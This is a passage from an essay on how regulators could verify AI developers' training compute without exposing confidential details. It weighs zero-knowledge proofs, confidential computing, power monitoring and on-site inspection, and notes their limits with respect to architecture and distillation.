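Zero-knowledge proofs of training remain far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At 20 million tokens per step, the invented model from the earlier calculations would need a million steps. Proving them at Kaizen's speed would take 28 years, and the invented model has 5,000 times as many active parameters as the image network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts the time to 17–31 seconds per step, but only for fine-tuning that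 adjusts a small set of parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well the finished model performs. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof covering 512 tokens of test text takes 131 seconds on one chip, after about half an hour to seal the parameters. They calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the model's parts, using artificial data. The proof doesn't show how much compute the developer used.

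*Confidential computing* is much closer to practical use. Chips that support it encrypt data while they work on it and produce a signed statement of which software they loaded, so a regulator could trust a program's count of operations without seeing anything else. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of 10% to 13% when training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters. At that rate, the invented model's $8.3 million training run would cost about $1 million more.

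They used a single machine with eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands of such machines. All the training overhead came from encrypting traffic between chips, and they did not measure traffic between machines. They also work for a confidential-computing company. They reported an overhead of only 1% to 3% for running trained models, whereas *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that an older chip produced 11.5% to 20.2% less output under load. The chips and software differed, so both results may be right.

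Neither benchmark tested whether the protection holds. *OVIG* (2026) calls it "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because of known attacks on such hardware. Confidential computing normally protects a customer from whoever operates the machine, but here the operator is the developer under inspection, with unlimited time and physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that governments could soon build on existing commercial products, but that research is still needed to make them resistant to a determined cheat.

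Methods that spot-check records need less computation but are at an earlier stage of development. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) presents a method that rechecks a sample of training steps in protected hardware while training continues, but its tests used RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, language models from 2019. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed training records, so far only for models that work on tables and images.

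Other methods monitor data centres from outside. Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and sends the regulator only the hashes. The developer can monitor that outgoing line to check that it carries nothing else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified training by its regular pattern of electricity use. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of runs that the operator hadn't tried to hide. A power meter can't show how large a model is, but it could expose a developer that trained one on chips it had declared idle.

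### Inspection, and what a number can't explain

Without waiting for this technology, a regulator can send inspectors to read the full file at the developer's office and bring back only their conclusion. The US programme for dangerous biological agents already uses inspections to confirm what laboratories have disclosed, according to McKernon and colleagues. Inspectors can check the compute figure against the training logs and the electricity bill without storing the underlying detail in a central database. They would still remember that detail, though, and a government would need enough skilled inspectors to visit every leading developer. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of this work.

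With these methods, the confidentiality problem looks solvable for compute, at least for declared chips and a simple threshold. The verified figures could also support an agreement to slow down.

Architecture is different because a proof can only confirm a statement that someone has already defined precisely. Liang and colleagues' method hides the model's parameters but not its architecture, which the auditor has to know before the proof can begin. Even if a later method hid both, the regulator would learn only that an unknown design had achieved a certain score, not why the model needed so little compute or whether other developers could soon do the same.

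Distillation can similarly make accurate numbers misleading. A sound proof that a model took only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train could still mislead an official who didn't know to ask whether the model had learned from a much larger one. To find that out, someone from the government has to interview the engineers about how they built the model.
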